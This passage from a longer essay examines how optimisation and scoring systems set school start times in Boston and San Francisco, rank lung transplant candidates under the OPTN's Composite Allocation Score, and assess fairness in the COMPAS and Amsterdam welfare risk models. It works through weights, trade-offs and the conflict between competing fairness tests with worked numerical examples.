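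The district released the new times in December 2017, nine months before they were to take effect, and people objected within days. More than 8,000 people signed an online petition. About 80 people testified against the schedule at a committee meeting, where parents carried signs reading "Families over algorithms", and five city councillors asked for a delay. Parents said their children would lose sleep, that they would have to pay for more after-school care, and that older students would finish too late for jobs and sports.

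On 22 December the *Boston Globe* ran an opinion piece by Joi Ito of the MIT Media Lab and Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts. They blamed the city's political process for the schedule and defended the algorithm, which had done what officials asked. The district dropped the changes the same day. Bertsimas and colleagues describe this as a delay to adjust the weights and constraints, while Goodman says Boston abandoned the project.

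### Why families rejected it

Ito changed his mind after meeting the researchers. In *What the Boston school bus schedule can teach us about AI*, he argues that people who had understood the goals would have agreed that the new schedule was better overall. The district reached about 10,000 people through 17 community meetings and other outreach, but according to Goodman it did not make clear how individual students' days would change or give families a chance to try out the model. After the schedule was withdrawn, the *Globe* published a simulation that let readers vary cost, parents' preferences and student health. Ito thinks this would have been very useful from the start.

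Poor consultation explains much of the shock, but probably not all of the opposition. Ito cites no survey of well-informed parents to support his claim, and he mentions a study that counts against it. Participants in that study approved of self-driving cars that would sacrifice a passenger to save many pedestrians, but said they would never buy one. A Boston parent could likewise understand and endorse every goal and still refuse a 7:15 start for their own child.

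Ito also thinks that well-off families protested loudest because they had the most to lose. The researchers showed him a photograph of the protesters, who were nearly all white, although white families made up only about 15% of the school population. Families who liked their new times may have paid less attention. Protesters are a poor sample of opinion, and the district gave in without finding out what the other families thought.

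But Goodman reports that two civil-rights organisations, the NAACP and the Lawyers' Committee for Civil Rights and Economic Justice, also opposed the schedule. They argued that poorer households would find it hardest to adjust because they already have less flexibility. This objection is compatible with the 54% figure, because even with an equal share of good start times, a parent on fixed shifts is less able to rearrange their work.

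Families seem to have objected mainly to losing arrangements they had built around the old times, including jobs, childcare and the school run. Ito and Goodman both think that dislike of having an algorithm decide added to the anger. But Boston kept the bus routes that the same team had designed with similar methods, and those routes left the average ride no longer than before.

### The cost of change

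The researchers could have included this loss. Their technical appendix lists "limiting change" among the aims the formula can represent, by penalising any start time that differs from a school's current one. They had explored this aim with the district, but it was not one of the four main goals.

Suppose the high school of 900 students could move from 7:30 to 8:30 without extra buses if an elementary school of 300 students moved from 9:30 to 7:30. If each early-starting teenager and each late-finishing child counts as 1, the swap improves the total by 1,200. It also moves 900 students by one hour and 300 students by two, or 1,500 student-hours of change. If each student-hour has a weight of m, the net gain is

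1,200 − 1,500m,

which is positive only if m is below 0.8. Leaving change out of the formula amounts to setting m at zero, and many parents evidently thought it was much higher.

A total also doesn't show how unevenly the changes are spread across schools. *Incorporating Equity into the School Bus Scheduling Problem* (2018), which grew partly out of work with a medium-sized school district, measures the harm to a school by how far its start time moves. One of its methods, called minimax, makes the largest move as small as possible. Suppose one plan moves a single school by 120 minutes and another moves five schools by 30 minutes each. The first has the lower total, 120 minutes against 150, but minimax selects the second because its largest move is only 30 minutes. Ito says the Boston team could also have added constraints to prevent extreme outcomes such as the 1:30 finish.

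A good argument against giving change much weight is that doing so makes the old, unfair schedule the baseline. Families who had enjoyed a good start time for decades would have a claim to keep it at the expense of those who had never had one. Goodman accepts that more stability would have meant less equity. A family also has to rearrange its childcare only once, whereas a teenager would benefit from the later start every school day. But that is little help to a family that can't find new childcare by September. Longer notice or a gradual change might have helped such families without giving up the fairer schedule.

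How much a schedule change would burden families is therefore partly a factual question. The district could have asked how many parents would need to pay for extra care, and how much. It would still have had to decide how many families should bear that expense so that a given number of teenagers could be better rested.

### San Francisco's interactive approach

In December 2020 the chief of operations for San Francisco's public schools asked Delarue for help with the same problem, according to UVA Darden, the business school where he now teaches. A new California law required high schools to start no earlier than 8:30 and middle schools no earlier than 8:00 by autumn 2022. The district's schools had as many as 18 different start times.

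Delarue and Martin, working with Zhen Lian, now at Yale, deliberately gave up some precision by using a simpler estimate of transport costs. This let their program produce a schedule in tens of seconds, compared with about half an hour in Boston. They narrowed the options to a few thousand schedules that would not greatly increase the cost of buses, and put them in an online spreadsheet. Officials could tick boxes to impose a requirement and see the best schedules that met it. According to INFORMS's *New Analytics Breakthrough Shows U.S. Schools Can Adopt Later Start Times* (2025), the tools also showed how each choice would affect community preferences and disrupt existing routines. Boston's main goals had not accounted for that disruption.

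This is *interactive optimisation*, in which people revise their aims after seeing what those aims produce. Boston's parents had rated start times a year before anyone showed them a schedule. *Optimization Meets Participation*, which concerns later work on San Francisco's school zones, identifies the same weakness in other planning, where people have less influence on the outcome if planners ask for their preferences before showing them workable options. A principal who asks for no start before 8:30 may drop the request after learning its drawbacks, or may discover a worse problem that nobody had thought to mention.

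By April 2021 the district had chosen new start times for all 133 schools, and it introduced them that autumn, a year ahead of the legal deadline. Every school would start at 7:50, 8:40 or 9:30. The schedule also aligned the finishing times of many neighbouring elementary schools so that their teachers could train together, and it saved nearly $5.5 million a year on transport. In *Algorithmic Precision and Human Decision*, Delarue, Lian and Martin call these the first start-time changes in the United States produced by optimisation.

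### How San Francisco families took it

The researchers' evidence of approval is a 2022 survey of about 27,000 parents and staff. INFORMS reports that a majority of the elementary-school families and staff surveyed approved of the changes. *Surprise?* (2023), a Georgia Tech student poster by Shrey Patel, gives more detail from 6,304 responses. The 27,000 figure is probably the number of people who received the survey, since the poster reports response rates from under 10% at some schools to almost 50% at others.

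Average satisfaction was 3.26 on a scale from 1 to 5, where 3 is neutral, but it depended heavily on which time people got.

| Group of parents | Average satisfaction (1 to 5) |
|---|---|
| Got their first choice of start time | 4.09 |
| Got their second choice | 2.73 |
| Got their third choice | 1.84 |

Parents who got their third choice rated their satisfaction below "somewhat unsatisfied" on average, even though the district had used the interactive method. Satisfaction also differed by race, from 3.68 among Pacific Islander respondents to 2.90 among American Indian or Alaskan Native respondents. Patel found that weighting the answers to match the district's population hardly changed the average, which is some evidence that it wasn't skewed by who replied. He also found that satisfaction fell by 0.031 points for each minute later that a school started, or nearly a point for half an hour.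 Even among parents who got their first choice, larger changes in start time were associated with lower satisfaction.

San Francisco therefore found a schedule that enough people could accept, though not everyone liked it. It is hard to say how much the interactive tools helped. The state law barred many schools from keeping their old times, so critics had to propose another change instead of simply opposing this one. The schools were also teaching online when the district chose the new times, so families had already lost many of the routines that Boston's parents fought to keep.

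Buses also mattered less in San Francisco. Parents for Public Schools of San Francisco's *Access at Risk* says a 2024 plan to end all general-education school buses would have affected around 2,000 students, in a district that had more than 50,000. We can't compare satisfaction between the two cities, because Boston's families never lived with their new times and nobody asked them the San Francisco survey's questions.

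Sources also differ on who used the tools in San Francisco. Drossman, Jacquillat and Martin (2026), in *Let's Have a Conversation*, say Boston's plan failed because people felt excluded, and list parents and principals among those who explored schedules in San Francisco. UVA Darden and INFORMS describe the users as policymakers and district leaders. If the second description is more accurate, the tools did more to help officials anticipate objections than to give families a say.

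Drossman and colleagues tested the value of conversation separately, on a simplified San Francisco problem with ten schools and 59,049 possible schedules. The two main aims were to spread students across the start times and to limit changes from the current schedule. One language model played a principal, parent or official, with a hidden formula scoring each schedule by how much that person valued it. Another model tried to find the schedule with the highest score. Over nearly 3,500 conversations, it succeeded 65% of the time, compared with 17% when limited to one exchange.

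This supports the idea that people reveal more of what they want when they can react to proposals. But each conversation had one simulated person with one fixed formula, so a best schedule always existed. Boston's parents had thousands of different formulas, so even if a tool found each parent's favourite schedule, the district would still have to choose among those schedules.

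## Donated organs: ranking patients by published weights

Surgeons have only hours to use a donated lung, so nobody can postpone the decision about it in the way that Boston kept its old school timetable for another year when it disliked the new one. There are also far too few organs. According to The Independent's *Less-than-perfect organs for transplant list recipients is Medicare’s latest proposal*, more than 100,000 people in the United States are waiting for an organ, and hospitals performed just over 49,000 transplants in 2025.

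The Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network (OPTN) writes the national rules on which patients are offered donated organs first. A federal agency, the Health Resources and Services Administration (HRSA), oversees it. The rules could aim for the fewest deaths on the waiting list, which would mean offering each lung to the patient most likely to die soon without it. They could aim for the longest survival after transplant, which would favour stronger patients. They could aim for equal access, which would favour people whose blood type, height or home region leaves them with few suitable donors. Or they could aim to waste as few organs as possible, which would favour hospitals near the donor.

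Federal regulation requires most of these at once. The lung specialist Maryam Valapour lists the regulation's goals as better access to transplants, fewer futile transplants, efficient placement of organs and a smaller role for geography. The regulation doesn't specify how much of one goal is worth giving up for another, so the OPTN has to decide.

### The lung score

Until 9 March 2023 the OPTN sorted lung candidates into groups, such as those with the donor's blood type within 250 nautical miles of the donor's hospital, and ranked them by a medical score within each group. A very ill patient 251 miles away could therefore rank behind a much healthier one 249 miles away. The OPTN then replaced the groups with a system it calls continuous distribution, which gives each candidate a single number, the Composite Allocation Score, for each available lung.

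The score is a weighted sum, like the total cost in Boston's school formula. Each candidate gets a rating from 0 to 1 on each criterion, and the weights add up to 100. OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* (2025) gives the original weights and those in force since 7 May 2026.

| Criterion | Weight before May 2026 | Weight now |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency (expected survival over one year without a transplant) | 25 | 23.61 |
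| Expected survival over five years after a transplant | 25 | 23.61 |
| Blood type | 5 | 4.72 |
| Sensitisation (antibodies that rule out some donors) | 5 | 4.72 |
| Height | 5 | 4.72 |
| Under 18 when listed | 20 | 18.89 |
| Has been a living organ donor | 5 | 4.72 |
| Placement efficiency (distance from the donor) | 10 | 15 |

For candidates aged 12 or over, the two survival ratings come from these formulas:

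urgency = (25^(1 − d/365) − 1) / 24

survival after transplant = D / 1,826

Here d is the number of days the patient is expected to live in the next year without a transplant, and D is the number of days they are expected to live in the five years after one. The first formula's value rises steeply as d approaches zero, so the sickest patients get far more urgency points than the moderately sick.

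Ana and Ben are two invented adults listed at the same hospital, with the same ratings on everything except survival. Without a transplant, Ana is expected to live 146 days of the next year, and Ben 292. With a transplant, Ana is expected to live 1,278 days of the next five years, and Ben 1,461.

| | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Urgency rating | 0.246 | 0.038 |
| Survival rating | 0.700 | 0.800 |
| Urgency points | 5.8 | 0.9 |
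| Survival points | 16.5 | 18.9 |
| Total | 22.3 | 19.8 |

Ana gets the lung. Now suppose the two weights still add up to 47.22, but urgency has a weight of w and survival has the rest. Ana leads by 0.208 on urgency and trails by 0.100 on survival, so she stays ahead only while

0.208w > 0.100 × (47.22 − w),

which means while w is above about 15.3. Below that, survival counts for roughly twice as much as urgency, and Ben gets the lung. The doctors' forecasts for both patients are the same in either case.

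But equal weights don't give the two criteria equal influence. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues report in *OPTN/SRTR 2024 Annual Data Report* that just over half the candidates on the list at the end of 2024 had an expected survival after transplant of between 1,360 and 1,485 days. The difference between the ends of that range is worth only 1.6 points, about a third of what a type O patient gets for blood type. This may help explain why they found no clear tendency for lungs to go to the people likely to live longest after a transplant.

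For each donated lung, the score determines which patient comes first, much as the count determines who wins a game of Go. But unlike Go players, patients join the list because they are dying, and they cannot refuse the scoring rule.

### Where the weights came from

The OPTN used two methods to help choose the weights. One was the *analytic hierarchy process*, in which people compare criteria two at a time. For example, a participant might say that urgency matters twice as much as survival after transplant and four times as much as distance, and that survival matters three times as much as distance. These answers conflict slightly, because the first two imply that survival matters only twice as much as distance. The method finds the weights that fit all three answers as closely as possible, which here are about 56% for urgency, 32% for survival and 12% for distance.

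In 2020 the OPTN opened an exercise of this kind to the public, including patients, donor families and transplant staff. It gave people outside the committees a say, but volunteers aren't a representative sample of patients or of the country. Combining their answers also means deciding whether a surgeon's comparison should count as much as a patient's.

In the other method, *revealed preference analysis*, analysts take lists of candidates ranked under the old rules and estimate the weights that would best reproduce the order. These weights show how much each factor counted in practice, but they also carry over any priorities that nobody would now defend.

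Valapour says that several rounds of this analysis produced weights of 15% for candidate biology (blood type, sensitisation and height) and 20% for patient access (age and past donation). The OPTN's Lung Transplantation Committee, which includes doctors and patient representatives, then asked for more analysis. The final policy gave patient access 25%, so the committee seems to have used the results as a starting point. Participants in the public exercise had compared goals, much as Boston's residents had, and the committee had to turn those goals into a ranking of patients.

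### Deaths and transplants since 2023

In its board paper proposing the score, OPTN (2021) promised fewer deaths on the waiting list, fewer flights to collect organs, smaller differences between regions and better access for children. The first results on deaths were very good. Weiss and Hawkins (2024), in *Lung Continuous Distribution One Year Monitoring Report*, compared the year before 9 March 2023 with the year after it, using rates per 100 patient-years. One patient-year is one person waiting for one year.

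| Per 100 patient-years | Year before | Year after |
|---|---|---|
| Transplants | 281 | 327 |
| Deaths, or removals from the list because the patient was too sick | 24 | 17 |

Later figures are less clear. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues count deaths among adults before transplant but not the removals, and report 13.4 per 100 patient-years in 2023 and 16.2 in 2024. They suggest that the low 2023 figure may have been partly temporary, because the new system quickly gave transplants to many of the sickest patients and left a healthier group on the list for a while. This is plausible, so the 29% fall in the first year probably overstates the policy's lasting effect.

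The evidence of a lasting gain is better for the sickest candidates, those expected to live less than 210 days of the next year. Their death rate fell from 214.3 per 100 patient-years in 2015 to 135.8 in 2024, though much of that fall may have come before the new score. The transplant rate for all adults reached a record 351.7 per 100 patient-years in 2024, but the number of donors also grew, so the score can't be the only cause.

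The new system was supposed to reduce flights, but the share of lungs travelling 500 miles or more rose from less than 15% to over half. People could call the policy a success based on deaths in its first year or a failure based on transport, and cite the OPTN's own goals either way.

### The error that hurt type O patients

Patients with type O blood can accept lungs only from type O donors, but type O lungs can go to patients of any blood type. The old groups gave type O patients some protection by ranking candidates with the donor's blood type ahead of those with other compatible types. Once the groups were gone, type O patients depended on their blood-type points for protection.

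Simulations had predicted that the new score would give type O patients more transplants, but after three months their share of transplants had fallen, according to the OPTN (2024) follow-up report. In July 2023 the network discovered that the forecast was wrong because the simulation had not screened out incompatible blood types, so it had apparently included transplants that no surgeon would perform (OPTN, *Early Lung Monitoring Report Shows Increase in Transplants*).

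The Board approved a new rating scale for blood type on 22 September 2023, and it took effect five days later. By then the error had lasted more than six months. OPTN's *Lung Transplants Continue to Increase Six Months Post-Implementation of New Lung Policy* reports that transplants for type O patients fell from 646 to 601 over the first six months. Lung transplants overall rose 11.2% over the same period, according to a *Chicago Tribune* article carried by Medical Xpress (2024). Type O transplants rose 11.6% in the three months after the correction, according to OPTN's *Lung Transplants for Blood Type O Increase*.

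The problem so far was mostly factual. The committee wanted to help type O patients but relied on a simulation that was wrong about how to do it, and it corrected the mistake quickly once it had better data. The remaining problem is harder to settle. Minutes of an October 2025 meeting (OPTN, 2025) compare the two years after the correction with the two years before the new system. Type O patients were getting transplants at a higher rate, waiting less time and dying less often on the list, but transplant rates and waiting times had improved more for patients of every other blood type.

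Type O patients are better off than they used to be, but they have fallen further behind other patients. In 2024 their transplant rate was 271.4 per 100 patient-years, against 907.9 for type AB. Valapour, Masotti and colleagues warn that such a gap is unfair only if equally sick patients have unequal chances, and they found that death rates had mostly converged across blood types. But about 14.5% of organs from type O donors were going to patients of other types, according to the OPTN (2025) summary of its two-year monitoring. Some of those recipients were not especially urgent cases, so the committee could do more for type O patients without taking lungs from people close to death.

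The committee planned to do so. It had simulations with blood type weighted from 0% to 50%. Larger weights narrowed the gaps, while total deaths and travel distances stayed about the same. But when the committee took its plan to the Board in October 2025, the Board told it to deal with another problem first.

### Deaths against compliance

The other problem was *allocation out of sequence*, in which an organ goes to someone other than the next patient on the ranked list. The regional organisations that collect organs sometimes skip patients because a donor's family or hospital has set a deadline, or because a surgeon has turned a lung down at the last moment. HRSA had found that skipping rose after the new lung score began. About 15% of lungs went out of sequence in 2024.

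HRSA thought distance was part of the cause. The new score put many distant hospitals near the top of each list, and each needed time to answer. One committee member estimated that working through the first 20 places on a list could take at least 11 hours. The Board therefore asked for changes that would make lists simpler and shorten journeys.

On 30 October the committee said it opposed any change expected to increase deaths on the waiting list (OPTN, 2025). On 17 November it considered three ways of giving more points for closeness, and 12 members voted to change nothing while they watched the trend (OPTN, 2025). When asked which option they would choose if forced, nine picked a weight of 15% with a new distance scale, and three abstained. In simulations, that option cut the typical journey by about 100 nautical miles and the number of hospitals in the first 25 places from 16 to 14. It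 also slightly increased deaths on the waiting list, though by less than the margin of error.

Three days later the Board adopted the fallback as an emergency measure by 30 votes to 2. According to the minutes of that meeting (OPTN, 2025), skipping had already fallen close to its level before the new score. A later summary (OPTN, 2026) describes the vote as a response to HRSA. The change took effect on 7 May 2026, more than five months after the vote.

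Suppose Ana's hospital is now 800 nautical miles from the donor and Ben's is 100.

| Rules | Ana's lead on survival and urgency | Ben's lead on distance | Who comes first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before May 2026 | 2.7 | 1.2 | Ana |
| Weight of 15 with the old distance scales | 2.5 | 1.7 | Ana |
| Since May 2026 | 2.5 | 6.5 | Ben |

The order changed mainly because of the new scale, which removes 60% of the available distance points between 400 and 1,000 miles. Raising the weight alone would not have changed the order. People who looked only at the published weights would miss the effect of the scale.

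HRSA's case is stronger than its critics tend to admit. A ranking can't protect patients if hospitals and organ procurement organizations ignore it, and HRSA estimated that skipping patients on the waiting list had affected about 90% of those on it. Skipping may also have harmed patients with type O blood. The committee heard in October that 87% of lungs from type O donors went to type O recipients when the list was followed, compared with 78% when it was not. HRSA's representative also said that skipping exposed the network to lawsuits, and that legal costs were taking money away from patients.

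The committee's doubts were partly about facts. Nobody could show that skipped patients were more likely to die, or that shorter distances would stop the skipping. HRSA itself cited research in which lungs given out of sequence travelled farther than the rest. Some members also thought that skipping sometimes saves lungs that would otherwise be wasted. The committee also made a value judgment that an orderly list was not worth risking more deaths.

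The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) wrote to HRSA and the OPTN in February, with the support of 17 other patient groups, to object that the Board had overridden its experts and that patients had no chance to comment first. It reports that an international society of heart and lung specialists made similar criticisms. Some of the opposition overstated the change. The five points came from every other criterion in proportion, and blood type, sensitisation and height together lost only 0.83, but one public comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy* describes the change as removing five points from biological disadvantage. Hard-to-match patients lose more from the distance scale, because they are more likely to need a lung from far away.

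The OPTN has promised monthly figures broken down by blood type, height and region. HRSA's representative told the committee that useful results would take about two months. A representative of the national transplant registry raised a statistical objection that seems more convincing, pointing out that deaths on the waiting list are too rare to show a significant change so quickly. The representative added that patients who wait longer may reach surgery in worse condition, which the death rate would not show. Public comments closed on 3 July 2026. The change expires in May 2027 unless the Board makes it permanent, amends it or replaces it.

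### Livers: circles in place of regions

The dispute over livers was more openly regional. On 4 February 2020 the OPTN stopped using its 11 regions and their local service areas to allocate livers. It began offering them to the sickest patients first within circles of 150, 250 and 500 nautical miles around the donor's hospital. Very sick patients in places such as New York stood to gain, because they often had to get sicker than patients elsewhere before they received a liver. Hospitals in parts of the South and Midwest stood to lose livers that had stayed nearby under the old system.

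A group of those hospitals and some of their patients had sued in federal court in Atlanta in 2019. The judge briefly halted the policy that May, but in January 2020 she declined to keep blocking it. As with New York's toll, the court was deciding whether officials had acted lawfully, so the case could not establish which map was fairer.

Supporters and opponents of the circles judged the same distribution of livers and patients differently because they counted different people. Supporters compared how sick patients on the waiting list were when they received a liver in each region, and by that measure the old boundaries were plainly unfair. Opponents counted everyone dying of liver disease, including poor and rural people who never reached a waiting list. Some of the states losing livers already had the greatest need by that count. The dispute is largely about whose need should count, since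 the supporters' measure leaves out people whom no hospital has listed.

In the lung score, points fall gradually with distance rather than dropping sharply at the edge of a circle. This still leaves the regional question open, as the change of May 2026 showed.

### Kidneys, and who runs the network

The OPTN had planned to extend continuous distribution to kidneys and other organs, but by November 2025 it had paused that work. At the meeting that changed the lung score, Board members discussed what the change would mean for restarting the work. The OPTN still allocates kidneys under the older kind of system, which uses a 250-mile circle around the donor's hospital. A separate plan for placing hard-to-use kidneys faster was further along.

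The network corrected kidney allocation in one important way without changing any weights. Hospitals used to estimate kidney function with an equation that included race and made Black patients' kidneys look healthier than they were, which delayed the start of their waiting time. In 2023 the OPTN required hospitals to restore the lost time. HealthDay's *Wait-Time Modification Policy Tied to Increase in Kidney Transplants in Black Individuals* (2026) reports that 21,119 candidates had received a median of 1.7 years by June 2025. The transplant rate for Black candidates rose by 5.3 per 1,000 listings when the policy began, then declined slowly. The rate for other candidates did not change significantly. This correction was easier to agree on than the lung weights because waiting time was already an accepted criterion and the equation had caused it to be miscounted.

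The people who make these decisions are also changing. A single contractor ran the network for four decades, according to Mondaq's *The OPO Rule And Your Hospital's Business Model*, and HRSA is now dividing the work among several. A newly elected board took office in July 2025. HRSA has taken over billing hospitals for the network's fees. The board's treasurer said in June 2026 that using several contractors had raised operating costs, according to the OPTN (2026) minutes.

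The organisations that collect organs answer to a different agency, the Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services, which judges them by results. On 3 November 2026 it finalised rules that should open 35 of their service areas to competition, according to Crowell & Moring's *CMS Finalizes Its 2026 Organ Procurement Organization Rule* (2026). An organisation that could lose its area has a strong reason to get each lung transplanted, even if that means passing over patients higher on the list, but HRSA wants the list followed. When a lung will soon be unusable, the organisation may be unable to satisfy both agencies.

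## Risk scores in courts and welfare offices: two fairness tests that cannot both be passed

In 2016 a dispute began over COMPAS, a score that American courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica and the score's developer, Northpointe, each applied a reasonable test of racial fairness to the same defendants. COMPAS failed ProPublica's test and roughly passed Northpointe's. Researchers soon proved that, for those defendants, only a score that predicted reoffending perfectly could have passed both. More time would not have resolved this conflict, whereas an organ procurement organisation can satisfy both of its agencies when it has time to work through the list.

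### The Broward County records

Most people who enter jail in Broward County, Florida, answer a questionnaire, and COMPAS turns their answers into a risk score from 1 to 10. Scores of 1 to 4 count as low, 5 to 7 as medium and 8 to 10 as high. The county uses the score mainly to decide whether to release defendants before trial. According to ProPublica's *Machine Bias*, courts use scores like this at every stage of criminal justice, starting with bond decisions.

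ProPublica's *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how its reporters tested the score. They obtained two years of scores from the sheriff's office, matched them to criminal records by name and date of birth, and kept the 7,214 people they could follow for two years. Following Northpointe's own guide to the score, they counted a new arrest within two years as reoffending. They treated a medium or high score as a flag, meaning a prediction that the person would reoffend.

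| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| No new arrest, low score | 990 | 1,139 |
| No new arrest, flagged | 805 | 349 |
| New arrest, low score | 532 | 461 |
| New arrest, flagged | 1,369 | 505 |
| Base rate | 51% | 39% |
| False positive rate | 45% | 23% |
| False negative rate | 28% | 48% |
| Positive predictive value | 63% | 59% |

The *base rate* is the share of a group who reoffend. The *false positive rate* (FPR) is the share of non-reoffenders who are flagged, and the *false negative rate* (FNR) is the share of reoffenders who are given a low score. The *positive predictive value* (PPV) is the share of flagged people who reoffend.

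ProPublica concluded that the COMPAS risk score was biased against black defendants. Among defendants who did not reoffend, black defendants were nearly twice as likely as white defendants to be flagged as higher risk, while white reoffenders were far more likely than black reoffenders to have a low score.

*Response to ProPublica*, on the website of equivant, the company that now sells the score, rejects the finding of bias and cites Northpointe's "analysis of ProPublica's data". Northpointe pointed to the last row of the table, where a flag meant roughly the same risk for black and white defendants. Other researchers found that each score from 1 to 10 also corresponded to similar rates of reoffending in both groups, a property called *calibration*.

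Some of the dispute was factual. Critics thought ProPublica should have flagged only people who scored above 7, but *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) found that the error rates still differed widely at that cut-off. *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019) found a more serious mistake. ProPublica's dataset contained too many reoffenders, which raised the overall base rate from 36.2% to 45.1%. Correcting this changes the PPV but has little effect on the two error rates. Better data could settle questions like these, but not whether PPV or the error rates are the right test.

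### Why the two tests conflict

The four numbers are tied together, as a simple count shows. Take a group of N people with base rate p.

1. Np of them reoffend, and the score flags all but the share FNR, so there are Np(1 − FNR) correct flags.
2. N(1 − p) of them do not reoffend, and the score flags the share FPR, so there are N(1 − p) × FPR wrong flags.
3. Of all the flags, the share PPV are correct and the rest are wrong, so the number of wrong flags is the number of correct ones times (1 − PPV)/PPV.

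Setting the two expressions for wrong flags equal and dividing by N(1 − p) gives Chouldechova's relation:

FPR = p/(1 − p) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × (1 − FNR)

If two groups have the same PPV and the same FNR, their false positive rates can differ only through p/(1 − p), which rises with the base rate p. The group with the higher base rate must then have the higher false positive rate. Suppose each group has 2,000 people, a PPV of 0.60 and an FNR of 0.35, and the base rates are close to those in Broward County.

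| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Base rate | 0.51 | 0.39 |
| People who reoffend | 1,020 | 780 |
| Correct flags (65% of those) | 663 | 507 |
| Wrong flags (two for every three correct) | 442 | 338 |
| People who do not reoffend | 980 | 1,220 |
| False positive rate | 45% | 28% |

The score passes Northpointe's test, but among people who will not reoffend, it flags those in Group A much more often than those in Group B.

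A designer can choose which measure differs between the groups. Lowering Group A's false positive rate to 28% while keeping the PPV at 0.60 would mean missing about 60% of Group A's reoffenders instead of 35%. Chouldechova calculates that a similar change in the Broward data would mean missing around 70% of black reoffenders. The designer could instead equalise both error rates and let the PPV differ. In the example, 71% of the people flagged in Group A would then reoffend, compared with 60% in Group B. Chouldechova thinks this may be the better choice in some cases, and suggests a different cut-off for each group as one way to do it. But then two defendants with the same score could get different labels because of their race, which is also an obvious ground for complaint.

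Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, prove a related result for scores that are probabilities, with no cut-off. They set three conditions:

- In each group, of the people given a probability of, say, 30%, about 30% should reoffend.
- People who do not reoffend should have the same average score in both groups.
- People who do reoffend should also have the same average score in both groups.

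A score can meet all three only if it predicts perfectly or if the groups have equal base rates. Chouldechova's formula has the same exceptions. A perfect score has no wrong flags, so the false positive rate is zero in both groups, and with equal base rates p/(1 − p) is the same for both groups. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that a score can come close to meeting all three only when its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. Their proof applies however the probabilities are estimated, so a judge who estimates risk unaided faces the same limit.

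### Who has reason to care about each test

A defendant who is jailed until trial because of a flag, but would not have reoffended, has good reason to care about the false positive rate. Chouldechova shows how a gap in that rate leads to a gap in punishment. Suppose a county held every flagged defendant for 30 extra days. At the Broward rates, black defendants who would not reoffend would spend an average of about 6.4 more days in jail than white defendants who would not reoffend (30 × (0.449 − 0.235)).

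A judge has more use for calibration and the PPV, because at the hearing nobody knows who will reoffend and the judge has only the score. As Kleinberg and colleagues point out, if a 7 meant a higher risk for one race than for the other, a judge who wanted accurate forecasts would have a reason to read the score differently by race.

Wrong flags add to the public's jail costs, and missed reoffenders commit new crimes. Chouldechova cites estimates that missing a reoffender costs from 2.6 to more than 15 times as much as a wrong flag. Someone who accepts the higher figure will want a low cut-off, even if it wrongly flags many people in both groups.

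The use of the score also affects which mistakes matter. Federal probation officers have a similar score that is meant to direct help towards people at high risk. If a high-risk rating brings a place on a treatment programme instead of a longer stay in jail, the people with most reason to complain are those wrongly rated as low risk.

### Objections to both tests

Chouldechova writes that fairness is a social and ethical concept, not a statistical one. A simple example shows how both tests can mislead. Suppose police begin arresting people in Group A for trivial offences, adding 600 people who all get low scores and never reoffend. Group A's base rate falls to 1,020 out of 2,600, or 39%, and its false positive rate falls to 442 out of 1,580, or 28%. The score now passes both tests, but it still wrongly flags the same 442 people, and police have arrested 600 others for trivial offences.

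Passing the tests doesn't prove that a score is fair. Failing one may still be useful evidence, because it reveals a burden that somebody ought to justify. Before ProPublica's analysis, few people outside the field had reason to ask why 45% of the black defendants with no new arrest had been flagged.

Another objection is that both tests rely on arrests, when what matters is reoffending. Chouldechova cites federal figures showing that police cleared only 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. If police catch a larger share of offenders of one race, the base rates will be wrong. For example, suppose 55% of both groups reoffend, but police catch 93% of the black reoffenders and 71% of the white ones. The records would then show base rates of 51% and 39%, and the whole difference would come from policing.

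This is a serious problem, but it doesn't favour ProPublica's test over Northpointe's. Some of the "false positives" may have committed crimes for which nobody caught them, which would distort both the false positive rate and the PPV. Surveys of victims might help to show how far arrests misrepresent crime. If the true base rates differed at all, some conflict between the tests would remain. If they were equal, a score could in principle pass both, though nobody could confirm from arrest records that it had.

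Abandoning the score would not remove the bias, because judges would still see defendants' arrest records. Chouldechova says many studies have found such instruments more accurate than professional judgment. Their accuracy is a good reason to keep the score if the aim is to predict who will be arrested, but a weaker one for people who think the arrests are the problem.

### Amsterdam's attempt at a fair welfare check

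Amsterdam tried to choose a fairness test before using its model. *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (Pulitzer Center, 2025), by journalists from MIT Technology Review, Lighthouse Reports and the Dutch newspaper *Trouw*, describes the project in detail.

When someone in Amsterdam applies for welfare, a caseworker decides whether the application looks suspicious enough to investigate. Investigators can demand bank records, summon applicants to city hall and sometimes visit their homes without warning. They find nothing wrong in more than half of these investigations. In 2019 the city began designing Smart Check, a model to make this decision instead of the caseworker. The city hoped to investigate fewer people, find more of the faulty applications and save €2.4 million a year.

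The model learned from 3,400 past investigations. It used 15 facts about each applicant, such as their assets and any earlier benefits, to produce a risk score, and flagged scores above 0.56. The designers left out gender, nationality and age, and avoided postcodes because postcodes can stand in for ethnicity. They also chose a type of model that lets people see how each fact contributes to the score. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's public entry for the project in the Algorithm Register, Smart Check only gave advice. One employee checked each flag, another investigated and a third decided on benefits.

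Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* explains the city's test of fairness, which was neither of those in the COMPAS dispute. The city wanted to equalise the *false positive share*, the number of people wrongly flagged divided by everyone in the group. The first version of the model gave these figures:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
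|---|---|---|
| All flags, as a share of the group | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of the group | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrong flags, as a share of all flags | 39.6% | 33.3% |

The model looks biased against non-Dutch applicants in the first three rows and against Dutch applicants in the last. The city chose the measure in the second row because unjustified investigations harm people, and it wanted to spread that harm evenly. It thought the last row, 1 − PPV, reflected the model's efficiency more than its effect on vulnerable groups.

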